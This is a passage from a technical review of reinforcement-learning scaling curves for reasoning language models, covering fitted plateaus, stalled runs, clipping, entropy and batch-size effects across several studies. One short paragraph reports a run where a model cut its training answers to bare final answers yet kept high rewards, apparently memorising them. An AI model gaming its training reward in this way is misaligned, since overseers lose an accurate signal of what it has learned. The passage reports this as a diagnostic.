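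| Sigmoid | 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 |
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 |

Fitted to the same measurements, the sigmoid gives a ceiling of 64.5% and the power law gives none below 100%. They differ because of the early part of the curve. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, a power law is steepest at the start and then flattens, whereas the sigmoid fitted to this run gets steeper until 10,909 GPU-hours. A power law can come close to that shape only by being nearly straight, which puts its plateau far above the data. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours removes some of the steepening part and lowers the power law's plateau to 74%.

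Khatri and colleagues rightly call the value of 1.0 clearly incorrect, but they know this because they continued the run and saw the curve level off near 0.65. The power law gives the correct plateau if it is fitted only to the later part of the curve, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. Far above C_mid, the sigmoid is practically the same as the power law, since it approaches A − D / C^B with D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B. The two formulas therefore give nearly the same ceiling once the run is close to it.

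The researchers also repeated a ScaleRL run three times to see how much A varies by chance. It varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. The repeats used smaller batches and far less compute than the 100,000 GPU-hour run, which they did only once. The margin also assumes that the sigmoid is the right formula. The two power-law fits differ by 0.26, or 13 times the margin.

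The search range can also affect the result. A fit that considers only plateaus between 0.45 and 0.80 cannot return 0.95, and a limit of 40,000 GPU-hours on C_mid excludes very slow climbs. The long run's fitted plateau of 0.645 and C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours are well inside these ranges, so the limits did not determine its result, but they could for a run that improved more slowly.

A sigmoid also allows for only one rise. If selection among modes had produced a false plateau, no curve fitted to the flat stretch would predict the second rise. The fit could also miss a slow, steady climb. The second half of the long run covers only a doubling of compute, so an extra improvement of 3 points per tenfold increase would have added just 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. Over several more tenfold increases, the same climb would raise accuracy far above 0.645.

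Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, fitted the same sigmoid to long runs in which a 7B model tried to prove about 3,300 theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tracked the share of these training problems solved at least once so far, which can never fall. The fitted plateau varied by 1.1% when they removed up to 30% of the points from the end of the run, or a random half of all the points. They acknowledge that nobody can observe a true plateau, so they use the fits to supplement long runs, not to replace them. Their new training method soon passed the plateau fitted to their best ordinary RL run. Even a stable fitted plateau is therefore a limit on one way of training.

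### Why a rising curve does not identify its ceiling

The difficulty with short runs is mathematical. When C is far below C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

In this expression, A and C_mid affect the curve only through the ratio (A − R₀) / C_mid^B. A run with a low ceiling and an early midpoint can therefore have the same early curve as a run with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint. For example, suppose two runs both start at 30% accuracy with B = 1.7. One plateaus at 65% and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other plateaus at 100% and reaches its midpoint at about 15,000.

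| GPU-hours | Accuracy if the plateau is 65% | Accuracy if the plateau is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 2,000 | 32.1% | 32.2% |
| 5,000 | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| 10,000 | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| 100,000 | 64.3% | 97.3% |

At 2,000 GPU-hours the runs differ by less than a tenth of a point, which is smaller than the sampling error of an evaluation like the one Khatri and colleagues used. At 5,000 they differ by about one point, and a slightly different B could hide much of that difference. The ceilings become easy to tell apart only when the lower curve approaches its midpoint.

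Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they trained small language models on records of human chess games and then on chess puzzles with RL. Their RL runs lasted between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, and most covered only the part of the curve before saturation. They conclude that a sigmoid's ceiling can be identified reliably only if the run is long enough to reach it. The data determined a sigmoid well enough for only the smallest of the four model sizes they trained with RL, which had 20 million parameters.

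For their main analysis, they instead used a log-linear formula, which has no ceiling to estimate, and related its level and slope to the model's pretraining. They treat the formula as an approximation to the rising part of a sigmoid. As expected, it fit poorly on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered, where the fitted slopes were too small because the curves had begun to flatten. A log-linear fit describes how fast a model improves over the measured range, but it doesn't show where the improvement will stop.

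### Two runs with similar fits and different continuations

Cheng and colleagues tested their fitted curves by continuing two runs that started from Qwen3-14B-Base. One trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted a log-sigmoid and a log-linear curve to the results up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

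They measured accuracy on five tests: MATH500 and two years of the AIME for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming and ACPBench for planning. Up to step 200, the two formulas fitted about equally well. With compute measured in GPU-hours, they differed by at most 0.04 on each test in R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for.

After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The mathematics-and-code run began to level off, and the log-linear formula increasingly overestimated its accuracy. The log-sigmoid curve followed that run better on MATH500, the AIME, ACPBench and the average of all five tests. In both runs, predictions were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

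The fitted ceilings show how little the first 200 steps had settled. Cheng and colleagues fitted each curve twice, measuring compute once in GPU-hours and once in training steps:

| Run and test | Score at step 200 | Fitted plateau, using GPU-hours | Fitted plateau, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics, LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
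| Mathematics and code, MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics and code, AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics and code, LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The values of 100% are the highest the fitting procedure allowed. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the fit by steps put the midpoint of the climb at about step 20,000, a hundred times as far as the data extended. Cheng and colleagues describe that midpoint as weakly identified. On AIME 2024, one of the fitted ceilings for the mathematics-and-code run is slightly below the score the model had already reached.

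Switching between steps and GPU-hours moved the fitted plateau by more than 10 points for the mathematics-and-code run on LiveCodeBench, although the change of unit should hardly matter. In these runs, the logarithm of GPU-hours was roughly a linear function of the logarithm of steps. If that relation were exact, any sigmoid in one unit would also be a sigmoid in the other, with different values of B and C_mid but the same plateau. Small irregularities were enough to shift the plateau that far because the measurements barely constrained it. Cheng and colleagues say that the fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings.

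The comparison shows that a straight trend over one range may not continue over the next. The number of steps is also a poor guide to how close a run is to its plateau. The mathematics-and-code run was levelling off before step 350, while some of Shen and colleagues' runs were still climbing after thousands of steps.

### A power law across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a formula that has no ceiling below 100%. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on mathematics and tested them on 500 held-out problems. Their measure is the error rate L, which is 1 minus pass@1 and which they call test loss. For a model with N parameters, they found

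log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

where C is compute in floating-point operations, E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) is the speed of improvement. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by the same factor, 10^(−k). Larger models improve faster, but the advantage of size levels off:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

In one fit, K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion, which makes k about 0.005 for the smallest model, 0.047 for the 7B model and 0.114 for the 72B model. A tenfold increase in compute then removes about 1%, 10% and 23% of their errors. The formula fitted the data with R² values above 0.99, and constants estimated from models of up to 32B predicted the 72B model's rate of improvement well. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

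Tan and colleagues describe a "saturation trend" in k(N), the speed of learning, as models get larger. This does not mean that a given model stops improving. Under their formula, every model's error rate approaches zero as compute grows, though very slowly. The 72B base model finished with an error rate of about 44%, and at k = 0.114, halving that would take more than 400 times as much compute.

This is no more evidence against a ceiling than a sigmoid fitted to a rising curve is evidence for one. The formula assumes that errors can fall to zero, and the runs were too short to test that. They lasted about 100 steps, one pass through the training problems, compared with 7,400 steps in the long ScaleRL run. Tan and colleagues also report an alternative S-shaped formula with two kinds of floor under the error rate. One depends on the size of the model, and the other would remain even with an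 infinitely large model and unlimited data. When fitted to the first 30% of the training steps, this formula closely matched the rest of each curve. So formulas with and without a ceiling both describe the same runs well.

### Why accuracy has to flatten

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so any log-linear rise in accuracy must eventually flatten, whatever RL does to the model. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run, the log-linear fit for AIME 2024 rises by about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute. Starting from 33% at step 200, it would reach 100% after about five more tenfold increases and then exceed it.

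A curve that bends as it nears 100% may also hide steady progress. If the odds of a correct answer grew tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy would rise from 50% to 91%, then 99%, then 99.9%. The plot would show a plateau, but the error rate would keep falling steeply, from 50% to 9%, then 1%, then 0.1%.

Scores with no upper limit avoid this problem. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) studies RL outside language modelling and uses an Elo rating, a relative score also used to rank chess players. In its experiments, average reward did not change smoothly with compute, but the Elo rating rose log-linearly, closely enough to predict performance at up to a hundred times more compute. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, but it shows that the choice of scale can affect whether a learning curve bends.

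However, the limit at 100% does not explain a plateau at 64.5%, because more than a third of the answers are still wrong at that point.

### What could hold accuracy below 100%

Some of the reference answers may be wrong. If 5% of the test problems had incorrect reference answers, a model that solved every problem would score about 95%. The effect can be large in automatically produced collections. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean and removed every theorem that a language model judged impossible to prove because of a translation error, which left 3,323. If those judgements were right, the best possible score on the original collection would have been about 66%. Wrong answers alone could explain the ScaleRL plateau only if they affected more than a third of the held-out problems.

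Length limits may also explain some of the missing 35 points. In the standard ScaleRL set-up, the model had about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and 2,000 for the solution, and an answer cut off by the limit counted as a failure. During training at the long run's larger batch size, the share of such answers occasionally approached 7%, so they could account for only a small part of the gap. The limit may have lowered the score further, because the inserted sentence makes the model answer before it has finished reasoning. A longer limit raised the fitted plateau in another of Khatri and colleagues' runs.

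Training may also run out of useful problems. ScaleRL goes through the same 52,000 problems repeatedly and discards those the model has nearly mastered, while problems the model always fails provide no reward signal. Fewer useful problems therefore remain as training continues, and accuracy on held-out problems could level off for that reason alone. Repetition itself is harmless in moderation. When Tan and colleagues kept total training constant and repeated smaller sets of problems, 25 repetitions made no significant difference to a 7B model, but 100 led to overfitting, so the model did worse on new problems.

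Settings that suit a short run may also limit the performance of a long one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of rollouts per problem increases with the compute budget and then levels off. But when Khatri and colleagues changed the number from 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size constant, the fitted curves were essentially unchanged.

Selection is the remaining candidate explanation. With B = 1.70, the long run went from 10% to 90% of its fitted gain while compute increased about thirteenfold. That resembles selection among a few modes, which produces most of its gain within a hundredfold increase in compute. The curve lacks the long, straight climb that answer reweighting can produce when the base model's success rates are evenly spread over several powers of ten. But the shape can't identify the cause, because a model that learned new methods from a limited set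 of problems could also improve quickly and then level off.

A sharper test would compare the plateau with the base model's performance on the same 1,000 held-out problems. Researchers could sort the base model's answers by solution method and estimate each method's accuracy on each problem. If training only selects among methods of fixed accuracy, the plateau should be close to the score from choosing the best method for every problem. A score of 50% would contradict that explanation, since the plateau is 64.5%, while a score of 65% would fit it.

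## How long have training runs kept improving, and what happened when they stalled?

The longest published RL runs last from about 3,000 to just over 10,000 steps, and some stalled partway through. In two well-documented cases, researchers got a stalled run to improve again by changing the training method, so the model had not yet reached its limit. The gains that followed were modest. Microsoft describes a longer period of improvement, but it switched to newer base models during that time.

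### Runs of thousands of steps

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known early example of sustained improvement. Its AIME score rose by 62 points over 10,400 steps, but it started below 16%, so it had much more room to improve than a model that already reasons well.

Later in 2025, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA tried long training in a project called ProRL. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for about 2,000 steps, which took 16,000 GPU-hours. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL's gains as roughly log-linear in training time and reports that a second version, ProRLv2, had reached a plateau by step 3,000.

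Step counts from different runs are hard to compare because the number of rollouts per step varies. R1-Zero used 512 rollouts per step. Liu and colleagues list 512 problems with 16 attempts each for ProRLv2, or 8,192 rollouts per step. At that rate, 3,000 steps amount to about 25 million rollouts, more than four times R1-Zero's total.

Training time is no better as a measure. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. RL on the 7B reasoning model first took 15 days. After the team improved the software, the same run took six days and gave similar results.

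Their longest run used a 32B model. The RL for the model's first release took about five days, and the researchers then continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That added about 113,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the longest ScaleRL run used. The extra 21 days would be about 1,800 steps at 1,000 seconds per step, the speed they give for a representative run. They report that the extra training improved the model, which reached 78.1% on the 2025 AIME. This run is limited evidence about RL in general because language models judged some of the answers, so not all rewards came from automatic checks of correctness. The researchers also continued only their best run, so its progress may not be typical.

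In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) at the Indian education company PhysicsWallah trained a model for university entrance exams, running about 6,000 steps on two GPUs. They started from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that could already reason at length, and trained small added components amounting to 0.15% of its parameters. Average pass@1 on the exams rose from 83.0% to 89.0%, and answers became less than half as long. On AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, pass@1 was 86.67% both before and after training. Thousands of steps can therefore improve performance on problems like those in training without helping on harder ones.

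### Restarting a stalled run with more attempts per problem

Liu and colleagues continued training the stalled ProRLv2 model in two ways. One continuation kept the original 16 attempts per problem. The other, which they call BroRL, used 512 attempts per problem but fewer problems per step. Both used 64 GPUs. The researchers tested the models on mathematics, programming and Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles:

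| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts, 225 steps | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 attempts, 535 steps | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts, 107 steps | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 attempts, 191 steps | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 attempts, the mathematics score rose slightly and then stopped improving. With 512, all three scores were still rising at the last measurement, though the restart added only 1.3 points in mathematics and 2.2 in programming. In a separate comparison on more than 10,000 problems, after about 140 hours of each kind of training, BroRL scored an average of 0.33 percentage points higher. That difference is small, but the sample was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

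Liu and colleagues attribute the stall to correct options that the model does not sample. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an update that makes some options more likely makes others less likely. Their main theorem covers one update to the choice of a single token and splits the change in the total probability of correct tokens into three parts. Rewarding sampled tokens that are correct and penalizing those that are wrong never lower that total. The third part, which comes from unsampled tokens, can raise or lower it, so the update can take probability away from correct tokens that the model did not try.

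This effect shrinks as the number of attempts N grows. Its size depends on a sum in which a token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N on average. Going from 16 to 512 attempts almost eliminates the contribution of a token with a 5% probability, but reduces that of a token with a 0.1% probability by only 39%. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect improvement where the correct option is very rare. It also covers only single tokens, while a real solution is a chain of thousands.

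The experiment changed more than the number of attempts, so it can't establish that extra attempts caused the improvement. BroRL's steps contained 65,536 rollouts, eight times as many as before, and the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each update) to about 2.8 times its earlier value. Larger batches give less noisy updates, however the rollouts are divided among problems. A run with 4,096 problems and 16 attempts each would have tested whether batch size explains the improvement. ScaleRL's curves barely differed between 8 and 32 attempts, though 32 is far below 512. The researchers also doubled the length limit to 16,384 tokens for the further training, which may explain some of the improvement over step 3,000.

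Whichever change mattered, this model could score higher than 61.69 in mathematics. The result is still compatible with answer reweighting, because more attempts produce more correct answers for training to reinforce.

### A plateau caused by the learning rate

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a simpler cause in their own training. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. They rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside a required marker. They therefore measured "strict" accuracy, which requires both, and "lenient" accuracy, which ignores the marker.

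Over 600 steps, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the apparent progress came from the model learning to mark its answers. To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on the base model and all the RL checkpoints together so they could follow the same features throughout training. RL mostly strengthened features related to layout, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. When the researchers strengthened these features in the base model without any RL, strict accuracy reached 19.2%.

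Accuracy then seemed to level off. Du and colleagues attribute this to their gradual reduction of the learning rate, which flattens the curve even if the model has more to learn. They restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, and the model now marked 98.3% of its answers correctly.

The study gives the starting point for this gain as 30.0%, but its table labels that score as the base model's. The other figures in that row, 5.0% strict accuracy and 10.8% of answers marked, also fit the base model and not the end of the 600-step run. Using the 600-step score would hardly change the size of the gain, because lenient accuracy was 30.8% at that point. The sample size matters more, because the study's confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems. On a test of that size, the improvement from 30.0% to 40.8%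 is 13 more correct answers, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if the two scores are independent.

Du and colleagues also checked whether RL had solved problems that the base model couldn't. They took 29 grade-school word problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but that the RL-trained model answered correctly. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5% per attempt, so on these problems RL had only made fairly common successes more reliable.

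That check used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a different run. It is good evidence of answer reweighting on easy problems, but it cannot show whether the 2,000 extra steps added anything new to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Testing that would require sampling Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct many times on the problems it solved only after the restart.

### Microsoft's climb across several base models

Microsoft AI's June 2026 report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes log-linear improvement over many thousands of steps. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Its developers excluded text generated by language models from the pretraining data as far as they could, and they started RL from a checkpoint that had not been trained on the long reasoning traces used to train many other models. They trained separate specialists, then combined them into one model. The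 longest run was for science, mathematics and competitive programming.

Microsoft AI describes the model as developing its reasoning abilities from scratch, but the pretraining data included textbooks, academic papers and code, so the base model had seen many human solutions. The final combined model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, which is less than one wrong answer on average per attempt at the 30 problems. Further progress would therefore barely show on this test.

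Microsoft AI used several methods to keep the model improving. One was to control entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Too little entropy makes the attempts at a problem nearly identical, which leaves GRPO with little to compare, while too much makes the model's choices close to random. Microsoft AI aimed for an average of 0.3 per token, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91% and 9%.

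The control adjusts GRPO's clipping limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. Microsoft AI let this limit vary between 2.5 and 5 times the old probability. The system raised the limit by 0.25 after a step with entropy below the target and lowered it by 0.25 after a step with entropy above the target. This mainly affects rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 90% cannot double. A token with a probability of 1% can rise toward 2.5% at the tightest setting, or 5% at the loosest, before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further.

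Another method, self-distillation, let the model keep improving after a collapse. The developers collected about a million correct solutions from the RL run, fine-tuned a pre-RL checkpoint on them, and restarted RL. Going back to an earlier RL checkpoint often failed because the fault could be present in the parameters long before accuracy dropped. Later training went better when the solutions came from a range of strong checkpoints than when they all came from the final RL checkpoint. Microsoft AI suggests that the greater variety helped the model explore.

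The developers also raised the limit on answer length in repeated doublings, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so the model could eventually use 16 times as many tokens on a problem. They started low to save computation while the model was still weak and rarely needed long answers. They penalized long answers, especially on easy problems, until the limit reached 128,000 tokens. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral reports gains from longer outputs during RL, because the model could then finish its reasoning on the hardest problems. Longer answers may also explain some of Microsoft's improvement.

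The curve also joins runs from several base models, which the plot shows in different colours. When a newer pretrained checkpoint became available, the developers fine-tuned it on solutions from the earlier RL training and continued RL from there. Better pretraining may therefore account for some of the rise, and the curve cannot show that any one base model would have kept improving.

Switching base models could hide a plateau. For example, one base model might level off at 60% and a newer one at 75%. If the developers switch when the first has reached 58%, the combined curve can pass 60% without showing the first model's plateau. Each switch also changes what counts as an existing ability, because the new base model has learned from a million solutions before its own RL begins.

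During the climb, the model trained only on problems it sometimes solved. It first made 16 attempts at each problem, and the system dropped the problem unless between 5% and 80% of the attempts succeeded. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining problem, and training used only problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%. A problem that the model solved once in a hundred attempts would almost never pass this filter.

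Microsoft's run therefore did not depend on rare successes on very hard problems, as answer reweighting does when the model learns each problem separately. The model must have become able to solve those problems some other way, perhaps through longer answers, a better base model, or practice on easier problems that use the same strategies. Practice on easier problems could have helped by teaching the model to select among existing strategies shared across problems, or by teaching it new ones.

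In one of Microsoft AI's examples of how the reasoning changed, a weaker checkpoint guessed possible solutions to an AIME problem from numbers in the question. A stronger checkpoint derived four candidates, tested each one and rejected the one that broke a condition. Individual examples like this do not show how often the starting model would have used the better approach.

### What makes a run stall

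A flat curve can have several causes, which differ in their other signs and in what gets the run moving again:

| Cause | Other signs | Change that could restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| Instability | Accuracy suddenly drops | Fix the fault and restart from a healthy model |
| Shrinking learning rate | The curve flattens as the updates get smaller | Keep the learning rate constant |
| Lost variety | Attempts at the same problem become alike | Loosen clipping or make more attempts |
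| Exhausted problems | Most groups of attempts all succeed or all fail | Add problems of suitable difficulty |
| Limit of the model | The curve stays flat after the other changes | Use a larger or better pretrained model |

The clearest evidence about stalled runs concerns instability. Microsoft AI used one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In early runs, these differences sometimes built up until accuracy collapsed. Collapses became less frequent as the developers improved the software and the algorithm. Ettinger and colleagues also lost at least a day of their five-day run to stability problems. We can't tell from such failures how much more the model could have learned.

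Lost variety is harder to identify from a performance curve. The ProRLv2 stall may be an example, because Liu and colleagues' theory predicts that small groups of attempts can lower the probability of correct options the model has not sampled. But a shortage of useful problems would also explain the restart. With 16 attempts per problem, the system discarded 59% of the rollouts because every attempt in the group had succeeded or every attempt had failed. With 512 attempts, it discarded 38%, so some problems that had seemed exhausted were still useful for training.

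Training problems can be exhausted because they are too easy or too hard for the model. If the model always succeeds, it needs harder problems, and Rastogi and colleagues increased the difficulty whenever the accuracy reward stayed above 0.7 for about 20 steps. A model that always fails needs more attempts, outside help or easier problems that lead toward the hard ones. In the last 700 steps, Rastogi and colleagues introduced the problems that the base model had failed in all four test attempts and raised the number of attempts per problem from 64 to 128. They published scores only for the start and end of training, so the effect of this last phase is unknown.

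Reward can also stay high after useful learning has stopped. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the model's responses to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 but still received high rewards. The model gave only final answers to these problems while still writing solutions of normal length for new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the training answers. Accuracy on new problems is therefore a better guide than training reward to whether a run has stalled.

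A limit of the model itself is the hardest cause to establish, because a flat curve shows only that the changes tried so far have not helped. The ScaleRL plateau near 64.5% may reflect such a limit, since the run was stable and its curve had visibly flattened. Another possible case is in BroRL, where a few tests did not improve consistently with either 16 or 512 attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 attempts may still be too few for the harder problems, but a limit of the 1.5B model would produce the same result. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a larger or better pretrained model on the same problems with the same recipe and checking whether it stalls at the same level.

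## What moves the plateau?

Both the training method and the base model affect the plateau. In the ScaleRL experiments, changes in training raised one 8B model's fitted plateau from 0.52 to 0.645, and a larger model trained with the same recipe had a fitted plateau of 0.710. In chess experiments, longer pretraining alone raised a small model's plateau from 0.12 to 0.47.

### Changes in A in the ScaleRL experiments

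Khatri and colleagues compared runs by the upper level, A, of the sigmoid they fitted to each. These changes made the most difference:

| Change | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer (early recipe) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

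The first three rows use the same 8B model, so the base model alone cannot have set its plateau. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. It overtook the 8B model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in architecture and size, and probably in pretraining, so the comparison can't show which of these differences raised the plateau.

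The gains of 0.035 from longer answers and larger batches only slightly exceed the study's margin of error of 0.02. When the researchers varied only the number of attempts per problem, which they regard as making no real difference, A still ranged from 0.585 to 0.610.

The larger batch also took longer to approach its plateau. Based on the fitted values, the run with 768 rollouts per step had made 97% of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, while the run with 2,048 had made 66%. A researcher who stopped both runs early could easily have chosen the batch size with the lower plateau.

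The gain from precision is the largest of the three on the 8B model, but also the least certain. These early comparisons mostly lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits usually left out the first 1,500. The early recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so the value of 0.52 may partly reflect a run that was close to breaking down.

Precision matters, however, because the programs for generating answers and updating the model calculated slightly different token probabilities, as in Microsoft's set-up. The update depends on the ratio between the current probability of a token and its probability when the model generated it. Rounding errors distort that ratio and are especially large in the last layer, which produces the score for each possible token. Using 32-bit numbers there reduces the error. This change raised the fitted plateau by nine points without adding any knowledge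 to the base model.

### Why the clipping threshold changes A

DAPO is a variant of GRPO with separate clipping limits for raising and lowering a token's probability. Khatri and colleagues found that loosening the upper limit raises the plateau, A, until the limit reaches its best range, and that loosening it further lowers A. This is unusual, since most settings of this kind affect only how quickly a run improves.

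A tight limit mainly holds back rare tokens. With a threshold of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the loss stops increasing it. The limit matters more when an older version of the model generated the answers, and in these runs that version could be up to eight updates behind.

Clipping alone would only slow the rare token's rise, because each new batch of answers resets the probability from which the limit is measured. The token could go from 1% to 50% in 22 rounds at a threshold of 0.2, or in 16 at 0.28. The plateau is probably lower because common tokens absorb the probability in the meantime and the rare token appears in fewer and fewer answers, until no successful answers containing it are left to reinforce.

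Measurements of entropy support this explanation. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), raising the upper threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 stopped entropy from collapsing and even increased it. But according to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), too much entropy obscures the learning signal, and raising the threshold prevents the collapse but not a later stall. An intermediate threshold would therefore give the highest plateau, as Khatri and colleagues observed.

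ScaleRL avoids much of this sensitivity with a different loss, CISPO, which limits how much weight a token can receive but never drops the token from the update. Upper limits of 4, 5 and 8 gave practically the same results.

### Why most parts of the final recipe affected only speed

After assembling ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues reverted one component at a time to its earlier setting and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the plateaus were within the 0.02 margin of error, including those for lower precision and the DAPO loss. The versions differed mainly in speed. The steepness B was 1.77 with the DAPO loss and 2.01 with CISPO, so reaching 90% of the gain would take about 12 times as much compute as reaching 10% with DAPO, and about nine times as much with CISPO.

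The earlier nine-point gain from precision is consistent with this result because the two tests changed different recipes. The early recipe used the DAPO loss, which is sensitive to errors in the probability ratio. The final recipe uses CISPO, which makes those errors less harmful, so removing the precision fix has little effect. Going back to DAPO also has little effect while the precision fix is still in place. Removing one safeguard at a time can't show what happens when both are missing.

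The safeguards may also matter more for some models than others. Removing the precision fix from ScaleRL did make performance worse on Scout.

Seven altered recipes reached about the same level, which is some evidence that they shared a limit. That limit isn't necessarily the base model, because the recipes also used the same problems, batch size and maximum answer length. Khatri and colleagues raised A by changing either the batch size or the maximum answer length.

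### A ceiling set by entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed predicting the plateau from entropy instead. They ran RL on 11 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, without a KL penalty or any other measure to preserve entropy. Entropy fell quickly, and accuracy levelled off as entropy ran out. In runs of 2,400 updates, the first 200 accounted for an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

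They found that a simple formula relates accuracy R to average entropy per token H:

R = b − a × e^H

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and since entropy cannot go below zero, accuracy cannot exceed b − a. For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at an entropy of 0.1, and at most 50%. A run that has reached an entropy of 0.1 can therefore gain only about two more percentage points, however long it continues.

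When fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Its constants changed smoothly with model size and hardly differed between three RL algorithms. Cui and colleagues concluded that the constants reflect the model and its training data.

Selection would produce a curve like this. For example, a model might have many strategies with accuracies of 60%, 59%, 58% and so on, and RL might gradually drop the worst ones and use the rest equally often. When N strategies remain, the entropy H of the choice among them is ln N, so e^H = N. Average accuracy is 50.5% with 20 strategies, 55.5% with 10 and 60% with one, so the ceiling is the accuracy of the best strategy. These values fit the formula exactly, with a = 0.5% and b = 60.5%.

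*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) derives the same relation from a more realistic model of selection, in which better strategies gain weight exponentially. The derivation assumes that each strategy's accuracy stays fixed and that the base model uses all strategies equally often. If the best strategies are not evenly spaced in accuracy, H in the formula is divided by a constant. The match shows that selection could explain the entropy law, but other processes might explain it too, because many kinds of learning make a model both more accurate and more certain.

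### The same entropy with different results

Two ScaleRL runs, with 768 and 2,048 rollouts per step, had nearly identical entropy on held-out problems at each step, but the run with the larger batch did much better on other tests throughout and had a higher fitted plateau. This contradicts the idea that the constants depend only on the model and the data, because then two runs with the same model, data and entropy would have the same accuracy. Khatri and colleagues conclude that entropy is not a reliable predictor of performance. The larger batch may have helped because it makes updates less noisy, so the model loses as much variety but keeps better options.

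Other experiments separate entropy from accuracy more directly. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 continued to rise and passed that of a run without the bonus, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. The entropy law implies a strong negative correlation between entropy and accuracy, which Jin and colleagues found for programming (−0.89) but not for five mathematics tests (−0.15 to 0.42).

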